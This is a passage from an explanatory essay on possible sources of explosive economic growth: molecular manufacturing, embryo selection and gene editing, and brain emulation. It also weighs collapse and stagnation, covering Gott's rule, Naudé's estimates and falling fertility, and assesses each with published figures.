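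The machines would have to make more machines of the same kind. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5×10^25 atoms. A single arm placing one atom a second would take about a hundred million times the age of the universe to assemble it, so a useful factory needs an enormous number of arms working at once. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler sketched a system weighing about a kilogram that could make roughly its own weight of products in an hour. If its products were more such systems, with unlimited materials and power, one kilogram of machinery would become nearly 17,000 tonnes in a day. No existing factory can reproduce itself at anything like that speed, which is why the idea appeals to people looking for the source of an economic explosion.

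The best-known objections came from the chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a molecule of sixty carbon atoms. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that controlling a reaction means controlling several atoms around it at once. The arms controlling those atoms would also be made of atoms, so there would not be room for enough arms (the "fat fingers" problem). Atoms would also bond to the arm and not come off (the "sticky fingers" problem).

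Drexler replied that he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom. Molecular machines are possible, since ribosomes in living cells already build precise structures by joining amino acids in a specified order to make proteins. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler hoped to use, and asked what chemistry he would use instead.

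Drexler made the stronger case in the exchange about fingers, but he did not win the larger argument. Ribosomes prove that nature can make proteins, not that anyone could build a general-purpose factory for diamond or steel. The physicist Richard Jones argued in *Soft Machines* (2004) that, at the molecular scale, heat keeps everything shaking and surfaces stick together. Cells use both effects, whereas Drexler's stiff gears and bearings would have to resist them.

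The US National Research Council reviewed molecular manufacturing in *A Matter of Size* (2006). It concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become, and it recommended experiments rather than ruling the idea out. Twenty years later, nobody has built the kind of machine Drexler described. Researchers have been able to position single atoms since 1989, when Don Eigler at IBM began arranging 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's name. They can now place individual phosphorus atoms in silicon for experimental quantum computers, design new proteins, and fold DNA into chosen shapes. These are steps towards precise construction, but none has produced a machine that can build copies of itself.

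### A thousand times more capital

If molecular manufacturing works, Hanson's 10% probably understates its effect. That figure is close to manufacturing's value added (what factories add to the materials they buy) as a share of GDP. Hulten's theorem instead weights industries by their sales, and American manufacturers' sales, including those to one another, are about a quarter of GDP. Improvements at each stage of a supply chain add up, so *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) derives the same weights from a model of firms' technology. With a weight of 25%, a tenfold gain in manufacturing would raise output by almost 80%, compared with 26% under Hanson's weight.

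Hanson also leaves out what happens after the factories improve. Much of what they make is capital, such as machine tools, vehicles, computers and building materials, so cheap manufacturing would lead every other industry to use more of it. A fairer test is to let the whole economy have as much capital as it could want. With capital's share of income at one third and the number of workers fixed, output is

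Y = K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

where K is capital and L is labour. Multiplying K by a thousand multiplies output by ten, because the cube root of 1,000 is 10. The next tenfold rise needs another thousandfold increase in capital. Workers become the bottleneck: a nurse with a thousand times as much equipment can care for more patients, but not for a thousand times as many.

Even a tenfold rise in output may be an overestimate, because the equation assumes that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 1. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for American firms. At those values, a thousandfold rise in capital would multiply output by only 1.4 to 5.

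This limits the total gain but not how quickly it comes. If self-copying machines gave the world a thousand times as much capital within eight years, and output rose tenfold, growth would average 33% a year. That would briefly be explosive growth, and a world ten times richer would be a radical change. Cost shares therefore give a strong reason to doubt that energy could cause a great acceleration, but a weaker reason to doubt that molecular manufacturing could. For molecular manufacturing, the uncertain chemistry is at least as good a reason for doubt.

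Sustaining such growth is much harder. If labour is fixed, the capital stock must more than double every year to keep growth at 30% a year. After thirty years, the same number of people would be working with 18 billion times as many machines, and they could not operate, repair or even find a use for them all.

A molecular factory might need no workers, as Drexler's designs imply, but that would remove labour only from manufacturing. For growth to exceed the limit, machines would have to do nearly all other work too, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. Molecular factories could make the robot bodies and computers cheaply, but something would still have to control them.

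## Biotechnology and brain emulation as other sources of minds

If a new acceleration requires something that multiplies workers, AI is only one candidate. Parents could have more capable children, people could work for longer, and engineers might one day copy a human brain into software. Hanson's argument from cost shares doesn't exclude any of these, because each would add to labour, the input with the largest share. They differ greatly in how much labour they would add and how soon.

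### Choosing among embryos

Fertility clinics already choose among embryos. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body, grow them for a few days and transfer one to the womb. Before the transfer, they can take a few cells from each embryo and test for single-gene diseases. Intelligence is much harder to predict, because thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on it. Geneticists estimate these effects by comparing the genomes and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of an embryo's variants, and parents can choose the embryo with the highest score.

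In a well-known 2014 estimate, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom simulated ten million couples and found that the best of ten embryos would have an IQ 11.5 points higher, on average, than one picked at random. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) compares this gain to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. But the estimate assumes that the genetic score used to choose the embryo perfectly captures the genetic differences between siblings, and no real score comes close.

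The expected gain is

gain = c(n) × S

Here c(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten draws it is 1.54. S is the standard deviation, in IQ points, of the differences between siblings that the score can predict. Shulman and Bostrom set S at 7.5, and 1.54 × 7.5 gives their 11.5 points. For a real score, S is 15·r/√2, where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population and r² is the fraction of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The formula divides by √2 because siblings differ less than strangers do.

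| Embryos | Perfect score (S = 7.5) | Score explaining 19% | Score explaining 4.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.0 | 7.1 |

Selecting the best of a hundred embryos instead of the best of ten raises the gain by only about 60%. The second embryo has a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, but the hundredth has only a 1 in 100 chance, and when it is the best, the margin is usually very small.

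The last column uses the accuracy of a score that Karavani, Zuk and colleagues tested in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). They simulated embryos by combining the genomes of real adults and found that choosing among ten gave a gain of about 3 points. A typical IVF cycle yields five usable embryos, which reduces the gain to about 2.5. They also calculated, using an approximate formula, that a thousand embryos would give only 1.7 times the gain of ten. The exact formula used in the table gives 2.1 times, which is still a small increase for 990 more embryos.

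A particular family also can't count on getting the average gain. In one of their examples, the score explains 15% of the variation in IQ, and a couple of average intelligence choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos. Their child would still have about a 1 in 4 chance of a below-average IQ. For height, Karavani and colleagues checked real outcomes in 28 large families with grown children. In most of them, the child with the highest score was not the tallest.

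Even these estimates assume that the chosen embryo becomes a baby. Some embryos do not survive freezing, others fail to implant, and some pregnancies miscarry. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* used data from two groups of real IVF patients and a score from 2016 to estimate a gain of 0.4 to 0.7 points after such losses.

### The market in 2026

Companies now sell embryo screening for IQ. UC Davis Letters & Science Magazine cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from August 2025 that parents were paying up to $50,000 for genetic tests, some of which promised to screen embryos for IQ. One seller, Nucleus Genomics, introduced new prediction models in September 2026. Its headline figure of 14.3 IQ points is the gap between the highest and lowest scores among ten embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* puts the expected advantage over an average embryo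 at about half that, 7.2 points. The company says its score explains about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability, which is why the third column of the table gives almost the same result.

Nucleus tested its models on about 40,000 adult siblings in Britain, and nobody has yet followed children born after this kind of selection. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog recommended that the company change or drop several claims, because Nucleus's evidence didn't show that it could identify the embryo that would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had advised in December 2025 that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, describes scientists as divided.

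Their numbers are closer than this suggests. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, estimates that using such scores to choose among ten embryos could add at most 6 points. The difference between 3, 6 and 7 points matters to parents deciding how to spend $50,000, but all three gains are too small to affect world growth much.

IVF accounts for about 2.6% of American births. If every family using it chose the best of ten embryos and gained the full 7 points, the average IQ of American newborns would rise by less than a fifth of a point. If every family in the country did so, the average would rise by 7 points. Ordinary changes in health and schooling may already have raised the average by more than that. *SRG 4*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions that IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of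 the twentieth century. Over those decades, American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. The comparison is imperfect because researchers disagree about how much of the rise in scores reflects a rise in underlying ability, but it does not support the expectation that a 7-point gain would set off an explosion.

The better argument for embryo selection is that a small rise in average IQ would greatly increase the number of exceptional people, and a few unusual scientists may account for much of the progress in their fields. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If the average rose by 7 points, about 1 in 175 would, roughly four times as many. This could noticeably speed up research, but it would require universal IVF, and the gain would happen only once unless each generation repeated the selection.

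### Several generations in a dish

Repeating the selection need not take several lifetimes. Shulman and Bostrom also considered iterated embryo selection, in which laboratory workers would:

1. choose the embryos with the best scores;
2. take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within six months or less;
3. combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos;
4. repeat until the changes are large.

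They estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten would add at most 65 IQ points, and ten rounds at most 130. No existing test could measure an IQ of 230, so the second figure mostly means that the children would be unlike anyone who has ever lived. *New Paper* (2013), from MIRI, the AI safety institute where Shulman had worked, suggested that repeated selection might be the only way besides brain emulation to enhance human intelligence by a very large amount.

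The second step has not yet been achieved in humans, though biologists have raised healthy mice from eggs made from stem cells. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making eggs from the nuclei of human skin cells. About 9% of those they fertilised developed for six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The median estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells was 2033, according to *Iterated embryo selection*. Repeating the process several times without accumulating damage would be harder than doing it once. The embryos would also need to descend from many donors to avoid inbreeding, so parents might not be closely related to the children they raised, which would put many people off.

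Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. *How to Make Superbabies*, by the founder of a gene-editing start-up, estimates that 500 edits could add about 50 IQ points, compared with 12 from choosing among 500 embryos, because the effects of edits add up while extra embryos mostly duplicate what the parents already have. But the same essay estimates that an embryo can take only about five edits today. The editing molecules have about a day to work before cell division makes them hard to deliver, and too many of them kill the cell. The proposed solution, which nobody has carried out in humans, is to edit stem cells in several rounds, check each round for mistakes, and then grow an embryo from a cell that has all the right changes.

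The estimate of 50 points also depends on knowing which variants cause differences in intelligence. A polygenic score can predict well using variants that tend to be inherited along with the causal ones, but editing those variants would have no effect. The essay's main evidence that large changes are possible is the modern chicken, which is about 40 standard deviations heavier than its wild ancestor. But poultry breeders had many generations to discard birds that turned out badly, which nobody could do with children.

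Cloning would need no knowledge of genes. A clinic would put the DNA of an exceptional adult into an egg, and the child would be that person's much younger identical twin. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the possible gain at three to four standard deviations, or 45 to 60 IQ points. That is less than the donor's own advantage, part of which came from luck and upbringing. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018 by the method that produced Dolly the sheep, but got only two surviving infants from 79 embryos. Human cloning is illegal in many countries, and as far as anyone knows it has never happened. A clone would also be born without the donor's knowledge, which a copy from Karnofsky's Duplicator would have.

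### Waiting for children to grow up

All of these methods produce babies. A child from an embryo chosen in December 2026 would be born in the autumn of 2027, start university around 2045 and finish a doctorate around 2055. Scientists often do their most important work a decade or more after that. If iterated selection became practical in 2040, the first children it produced would begin research careers in the late 2060s.

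That is slow, but it doesn't rule out radical change from biotechnology by 2100. The delay would have a more lasting effect on how fast an economy that depended on such children could grow, because each round of growth would have to wait for a new generation.

Erdil and Besiroglu's equations show how severe this limit is. With their exponents of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital, and Bloom's 0.32 for the returns to research, an economy whose workforce grows steadily ends up growing at

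0.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3 − 0.32) ≈ 1.8 times the growth rate of its workforce

The multiplier is above 1 because a larger workforce also pays for more machines and research. For output to grow 30% a year, the workforce would have to grow about 15% a year, with both rates compounded continuously. If a generation takes 25 years, each would have to be 35 times as large as the one before, which means 70 children per couple, or more than a thousand without any gains from research.

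Better minds could substitute for more minds. Couples would need only two children each if every child could do the work of 35 people from their parents' generation, and the next generation improved by the same factor. Nothing clinics sell today comes close to this. Iterated embryo selection or hundreds of gene edits might achieve it for one generation in research, where one brilliant person can sometimes do what 35 ordinary people cannot. Such a gain is much less plausible in nursing or construction, and tasks that improve slowly would hold back the rest of the economy.

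A complete artificial womb could let people have many more children by removing the need for pregnancy, but somebody would still have to raise and teach those children for two decades, which is itself labour. In 2017 doctors in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive for four weeks in fluid-filled bags, but that is still far from growing a baby from an embryo.

Longer working lives would avoid the wait, because the people already exist and have their skills. Suppose that everyone now works for 40 years and a treatment for ageing lets them work for 80. With the same number of births, the workforce would double over 40 years as people who would have retired stayed on, an average growth rate of less than 2% a year. Even if nobody ever retired or died, a constant number of births would add the same number of workers each year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. For now, even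 much smaller extensions are speculative. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates that editing the variants known to affect lifespan would add four or five years.

Biotechnology would become a serious rival to AI as a cause of explosive growth if researchers could reliably make human eggs and sperm from stem cells, or make hundreds of safe genetic edits, and if very large numbers of parents then used these techniques. Even then, it would most likely raise growth above 30% a year indirectly, because a generation of extraordinary scientists might invent something that people could copy faster than they can raise children.

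### Copying a brain into software

Whole brain emulation would be such an invention. An emulation would be a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Hanson described the steps in IEEE Spectrum. Technicians would first scan the brain finely enough to record the type and position of every part of every neuron, including the synapses where neurons connect. They would then need a model of how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Finally, a computer would run all these models together. Nobody would need to understand how the brain thinks, just as someone can copy a book in a language they can't read.

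Successful brain emulation would be close to building the Duplicator, since one person could be trained and then copied a million times. Hanson expected the first emulation to cost many billions of dollars, its first copy millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that a country that saves 20% of its output can grow more than 30% a year without new ideas if an artificial worker costs less than about $15,000. Raising an American child to 17 cost about $234,000 in 2015, excluding university fees, according to the US Department of Agriculture. If each new worker cost that much, growth would stay below 30% a year even if people invested everything they produced and children became adults overnight.

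Emulations would also largely avoid the weak links that limit other kinds of automation. Like the Duplicator's copies, emulations with suitable robot bodies could do nearly everything the original person can. This is why Hanson thought they would bring automation to its wide plateau.

Karnofsky's "digital people" include emulations but could also be new minds not copied from any brain. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), he argues that they would have a larger impact than the Duplicator, partly because someone could run a digital person faster than a biological one or make a temporary copy to finish a task. Whether such minds would be conscious matters a great deal for how people should treat them, but much less for growth, which depends on the work they do.

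### Worms, flies and mice

In 1986, biologists published the wiring diagram of the entire nervous system of a roundworm, which has 302 neurons. Forty years later, nobody has a model of this worm that behaves convincingly like the real animal. The diagram records which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one affects the next or how those effects change as the worm learns. Hanson expected computers and scanners to be ready for brain emulation within a few decades, but thought that models of the cells might take longer. The difficulty of modeling the worm suggests he was right that modeling the cells is the hardest step.

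Mapping has advanced quickly since then. In October 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simple model of the whole brain. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that a fly uses to start feeding, even though it treated all neurons as identical except for their connections and signal type. In 2026 the company Eon Systems joined this model to a simulated fly body, with separate software to turn the brain's signals into leg movements. These results are impressive for a wiring diagram alone, but they reproduce only a few of a fly's reflexes. Nobody has shown that such a model has the memories of the particular fly that was mapped.

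The largest maps of mammalian brains still cover only fragments. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing some 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of those neurons while the mouse watched videos. Modellers need both wiring and activity to learn how individual cells behave. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times as large as the mapped piece, and a human brain more than a million times. The MICrONS data take up 1.6 petabytes, so a human brain mapped the same way would need about two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives.

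The cost of reconstructing a neuron is falling. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates that it was about $16,500 for the roundworm and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and have far more connections than those of a fish.

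Computing power is less of an obstacle. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that running a human brain would take about 10^18 operations a second with very simple model neurons and about 10^22 with electrically realistic ones. Supercomputers passed the lower figure in 2022. In November 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese colleagues announced a detailed simulation of the entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. A Stockholm team had simulated 8 million neurons in 2004, as Hanson noted, but with far simpler cells. Neither simulation was an emulation, because the researchers generated the connections from general data about the brain instead of copying them from one animal.

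If an emulated mouse remembered a maze the original had learned, human emulation would become a serious rival to AI. The result would show that a scan of dead tissue preserves what matters and that the cell models are good enough. The remaining problems would mostly be scale and cost, which engineers have often solved faster than outsiders expected.

### What Hanson expected

In 2008 Hanson thought that copying the brain offered the best chance of reaching human-level machine intelligence within a century. He was sceptical of the alternatives. Some people had spent 23 years entering commonsense facts into a database called Cyc, mostly by hand, and others hoped that a new Einstein would find a general theory of intelligence. Hanson found such rapid breakthroughs interesting but unlikely to come soon. He developed his forecast at length in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy run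 by brain emulations.

Since then, AI that wasn't built by copying a brain has come to do a great deal of skilled work, while nobody has yet convincingly emulated even a worm's brain. His forecast was wrong but reasonable in 2008, when few people expected much from training large neural networks on text. The mistake doesn't damage his argument about labour, which applies to any machine that can replace workers cheaply.

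The argument from growth led Robin Hanson, the economist who made it best, to brain emulation rather than AI. He chose between ways of replacing labour using judgments about neuroscience, computing and the slow progress of AI research. People who now favour AI over emulation rely on newer evidence of the same kind, and the growth record they have is the one he used.

Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. Hanson counted emulations as machine intelligence, and a definition of transformative AI based only on its effect on growth could include them too. Under that definition, evidence for cheap artificial labour is almost automatically evidence for AI. A forecaster who means systems trained on data, like today's, has to assign emulation a separate share of the probability.

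## Collapse and stagnation as outcomes of an unusual era

If nobody finds a cheap substitute for workers, the unusual era will probably end without explosive growth. Growth could fade over a century or two, or a war or an epidemic could reverse it. The growth record is evidence for acceleration over these outcomes only if it fits acceleration better.

### What counts as a collapse

Archaeologists often use "collapse" to mean the end of a state, while Karnofsky uses it to mean a catastrophe after which the world never regains today's rate of growth. A more measurable definition is that world output falls by at least half and stays down for a generation. Stagnation then means that output grows by less than about 0.3% a year, the rate of 1400, for at least a century without such a fall. The Great Depression was neither, because American output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933 and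 recovered by the end of the decade.

Some collapses are temporary. The Black Death killed more than a quarter of Western Europe's people between 1346 and 1353, which F&D (2025), the International Monetary Fund's magazine, equates to a loss of at least 4% a year. The population took a century or two to recover, and meanwhile the survivors earned higher wages because workers were scarce. A collapse is permanent if humanity goes extinct or if the survivors never rebuild, perhaps because earlier generations have used up the easily reached coal and metal ores.

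A temporary collapse leaves open how the era will eventually end. If a nuclear war set the world back by three centuries, a second industrial era could still end in explosive growth, stagnation or another war.

### Bursts of growth that faded

In *Efflorescences and Economic Growth in World History* (2002), the sociologist Jack Goldstone described several periods before the Industrial Revolution when a region's population, trade and towns grew quickly together. He called them efflorescences, or flowerings. His examples include north-western Europe in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, the Dutch golden age and China under the early Qing emperors. Each lasted about a century and then faded.

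The Dutch had the highest incomes in Europe by about 1650, thanks to shipping, windmills and cheap peat for fuel. After about 1670 their income per person hardly rose for more than a century, though the country remained one of the richest in the world. Medieval Europe's period of growth ended much worse, in famine and then plague.

Goldstone thought that Britain's growth might have faded too if British engineers had not learned to turn heat into motion with steam engines. Growth usually faded in his cases, which is a reason to expect the present era to fade. But this era has already lasted longer than most of them, has spread to nearly every country, and has raised American incomes about twentyfold since 1870, far more than any earlier period of growth did.

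### How states end

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) defines collapse as a rapid and substantial loss of social and political complexity. Tainter argues that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, laws and public works. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones take more resources and achieve less. Rome's early conquests brought in treasure, but the later empire had to defend long borders with yearly taxes. Its emperors stretched the money by reducing the silver in the coins from almost 100% to less than 5% by about 270 CE. Eventually a society has no reserves left for the next invasion or drought, and some of its members do better without the state.

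In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp puts more of the blame on inequality. He examined more than 400 societies over five thousand years. In his view, elites who controlled grain and weapons took more and more from everyone else, until their society collapsed under a shock that a healthier one would have survived. He argues that ordinary people often lived better afterwards because they no longer paid taxes or tribute.

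Other researchers have measured how long states survive, using the same approach that medical trials use for patients. The key quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that an existing state ends within the next year. Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) covers 41 ancient empires, which lasted about 220 years on average. Their hazard rate seemed to be the same at every age. At a constant rate, an average of 220 years implies about a 0.45% chance of ending each year, or a 37% chance of ending within a century.

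*The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by Marten Scheffer, Kemp and colleagues, found a different result across 324 premodern states. The hazard rate rose steeply over a state's first two centuries and then levelled off. The paper is probably the better guide to how states age, since Arbesman's sample was too small to detect such a pattern reliably.

Neither hazard rate applies to the world economy. A state can end when a new dynasty or a foreign conqueror takes over, even if farmers keep growing the same crops. When the western Roman Empire fell, the city of Rome shrank from perhaps a million people to some tens of thousands, but China and India were unaffected. Nobody can count past cases to estimate how often a global industrial economy collapses, because there has been only one such economy and it has not collapsed.

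Past collapses may still show what makes societies fragile. Tainter argued that neighbours would take over or prop up a failing country today, so the next true collapse would have to be global. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be worse than the ancient ones, because few people now know how to farm and nearly everyone depends on distant suppliers. But a global economy can also send food to a region whose harvest fails, and its technical knowledge exists in millions of copies. These advantages would help with a regional disaster, but much less with one that hit every major economy at once.

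### Dangers that growth created

The unusual era directly produced two possible causes of such a disaster, one of which is nuclear war. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb less than seven years later. The project employed more than 100,000 people and used huge amounts of electricity, which no economy could have supplied in 1700. Nine countries now have about 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* (2022) that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through hunger, as soot from burning cities blocked the sunlight that crops need. Other researchers dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Billions of people would survive even under the worst of these estimates, so a temporary collapse is more likely than extinction.

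Engineered pandemics depend on more recent advances. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had built the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA fragments. The work cost about $100,000. An engineered virus could in principle combine features that natural selection rarely puts together, such as a high death rate and a long period in which people spread the disease before feeling ill.

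In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord roughly estimated the chance that various risks would permanently destroy humanity's potential within a century. He put it at about 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. These are personal judgements, and the pandemic figure is especially hard to check. But even if it is ten times too high, engineered pandemics would still be about thirty times as likely as all natural risks combined to cause such a catastrophe.

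The economist Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, reasons that humanity can't survive such dangers for ever. If the chance of nuclear war is p each year, the chance of avoiding one for T years is

(1 − p)^T

which approaches zero as T grows. With p at 1%, the chance of getting through a century is 37%. At 0.1% it is 90%, and at 0.01% it is 99%. The formula shows that a constant danger eventually becomes a near-certainty, but "eventually" could mean a century or ten thousand years. Governments can also change p. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired on 5 February 2026, which may have raised it, and a new treaty could lower it.

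### Gott's estimate

A well-known rule appears to give a date for the end of the era without using any facts about wars, viruses or economics. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published it in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He had first used the idea in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that, because nothing was special about the moment of his visit, there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. In that case, the Wall would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years, which is between a third and three times its age at the time. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), a critique by the physicist Carlton Caves, recounts that the Wall came down 20 years later.

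For a 95% range, Gott replaces the middle half with the middle 95%. At one extreme, only a fortieth of the total life has passed, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the other, only a fortieth remains, so the future is a thirty-ninth as long as the past. Naudé dates the industrial era from 1700, which makes it 326 years old:

shortest remaining time = 326 ÷ 39 ≈ 8.4 years

longest remaining time = 326 × 39 ≈ 12,700 years

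The era would therefore end between about 2034 and the year 14,740. Counting from 1950 instead would give a range of 2 to about 3,000 more years.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, explains what goes wrong when people apply Gott's rule to something whose age they know. About half the crowd at a baseball game are in the first half of their lives, but we can't give a 60-year-old spectator an even chance of reaching 120, because we know roughly how long people live. Caves picked six dogs that were more than ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by 2008.

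Gott applied the 95% rule to 313 world leaders in power on a single day in 1993 and later reported a success rate of 94.55%, with one case still undecided. Caves's argument predicts this result, because in a large group of leaders chosen without regard to how long they have served, about 95% will be in the middle 95% of their time in office. The rule can still be badly wrong about a leader who took office yesterday or one who has ruled for fifty years.

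Caves finds that the rule makes sense in one case, when someone has no idea of any relevant time scale. Technically, this means that the prior probability of a total lifespan T must be proportional to 1/T². The industrial era doesn't meet this condition. Gott's rule gives it a chance of 326 ÷ 8,526, or about 4%, of lasting more than another 8,200 years, but Karnofsky's calculation about atoms is a strong reason to think that growth of 2% a year can't continue for that long.

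Gott's rule also conflicts with the studies of past states on how risk changes with age. It implies that the industrial era's annual risk of ending, now about 0.3%, falls as the era gets older. Arbesman found that the risk for past states stayed constant with age, and Scheffer's team found that it rose. Gott's rule gives the industrial era an 18.5% chance of ending by 2100, compared with 29% at Arbesman's average rate.

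Even if we could reliably date the end of the era of steady growth, we would not know how it will end. Either a nuclear war or a world economy that doubled every year would end it, and Gott's calculation does not distinguish between them.

### Naudé's other deadlines

Naudé interprets the end of the era as a disaster. He compares the Industrial Revolution to cancer, which appears after a cell has accumulated several mutations and then grows until it kills the body. In his account, the world economy needed at least six difficult preconditions, or "hard steps", such as suitable institutions and access to coal. He gives several estimates of the time remaining:

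| Time remaining | Main assumption | What ends |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 to about 12,700 years | The present is a random moment in an era that began in 1700 | Industrial civilisation |
| 873 years (even odds) | 117 billion people have been born, and 134 million more are born each year | Humanity |
| About 414 years | Energy use keeps growing by 2.3% a year | Waste heat boils the oceans |
| About 26 years | Superintelligent AI raises growth to 35% a year | Waste heat boils the oceans |

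The figure of 873 years comes from the "doomsday argument", which treats people alive today as random members of everyone who will ever live. On that assumption, there is an even chance that at least half of all births have already happened. The argument forecasts a number of births, so the date depends on future birth rates. As Naudé points out, if fertility fell sharply and the population settled at 2.9 billion, the remaining births would last until about the year 5475. A shrinking population would seem to postpone the end of humanity, an odd result for anyone worried about low birth rates. Many philosophers also reject the argument's starting point, because a person is more likely to exist if there are more people in total.

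The heat calculation has a firmer basis. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever its source. Waste heat is a minor problem now, because the world uses about 18 terawatts and the earth absorbs 121,500 from the sun. But if energy use grew by 2.3% a year for four centuries, people would produce more heat than the sun supplies, so there is good reason to think that energy use on earth can't keep growing for that long. Economic output could keep growing if people kept finding ways to produce more value with the same energy, as Americans have done since the 1970s. Reaching a limit need not mean collapse, since people could stop increasing their energy use well before the oceans boiled.

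The 26-year estimate also contains an error. Naudé assumes that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast as output, which gives 31.5% a year, but he then divides by output's growth rate of 35%. The corrected figure is about 30 years, and it assumes that nobody slows growth as the planet heats up.

His evidence for the hard steps is weaker still. When he fitted the hard-steps formula to output from year 1 to 1700, he got an exponent of 0.6, but six steps would require an exponent of 6. He responded by constructing a new output series that fits six steps. The cancer analogy therefore rests on his reading of economic history, without independent support from the output data.

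In *Melancholy Hues*, Naudé (2023) was somewhat more hopeful. He also called societal collapse inevitable, but thought people could manage it to reduce the harm, and that "rebound growth" might follow in a new kind of economy. By the definitions above, that would be a temporary collapse at most.

### Running short of ideas and people

The evidence for stagnation comes mostly from the present, and it is better than the evidence for any date of collapse. Bloom and colleagues, whose estimate of the returns to research appeared in the test for acceleration, published their results in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divide growth into two parts:

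growth from ideas = number of researchers × growth produced by each researcher

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity in computer chips by comparing research spending with the rate at which engineers packed more transistors onto a chip. Doubling the density took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. The paper finds the same pattern in farming and medicine, and estimates that each researcher's contribution to growth in the American economy as a whole halves every 13 years. The number of researchers would then have to double every 13 years just to keep growth steady.

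Companies and governments have so far managed something close to this by training more scientists, but a shrinking population would make it much harder. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% probability that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. In the central projection, summarised in IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, the population reaches 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls slowly to 10.2 billion by 2100. More than two-thirds of people already live in countries where fertility is too low to replace the population, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?*. The world's population is still growing because the large generations born when fertility was higher are now having children.

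Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, expect the decline much sooner. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), world fertility is probably already below replacement. They fitted a model to 236 countries and territories and found that 219 had a downward trend of their own, with none levelling off. They project that the population will peak at 9.0 billion in 2056, as Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026) reports. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde attributes the trend to modern life, which makes it easy to have no children and expensive to have a third. He and Norrick call this a conjecture. The UN's figures have repeatedly been too high for countries where births fell fast, so the earlier peak deserves serious weight, although fertility projections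 several decades ahead have often been too high or too low.

Once population decline begins, it could be quick by historical standards. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before, and with 30 years between generations the population would shrink by 1.1% a year. In two centuries, it would fall from nine billion to about one billion, the world's population in 1800.

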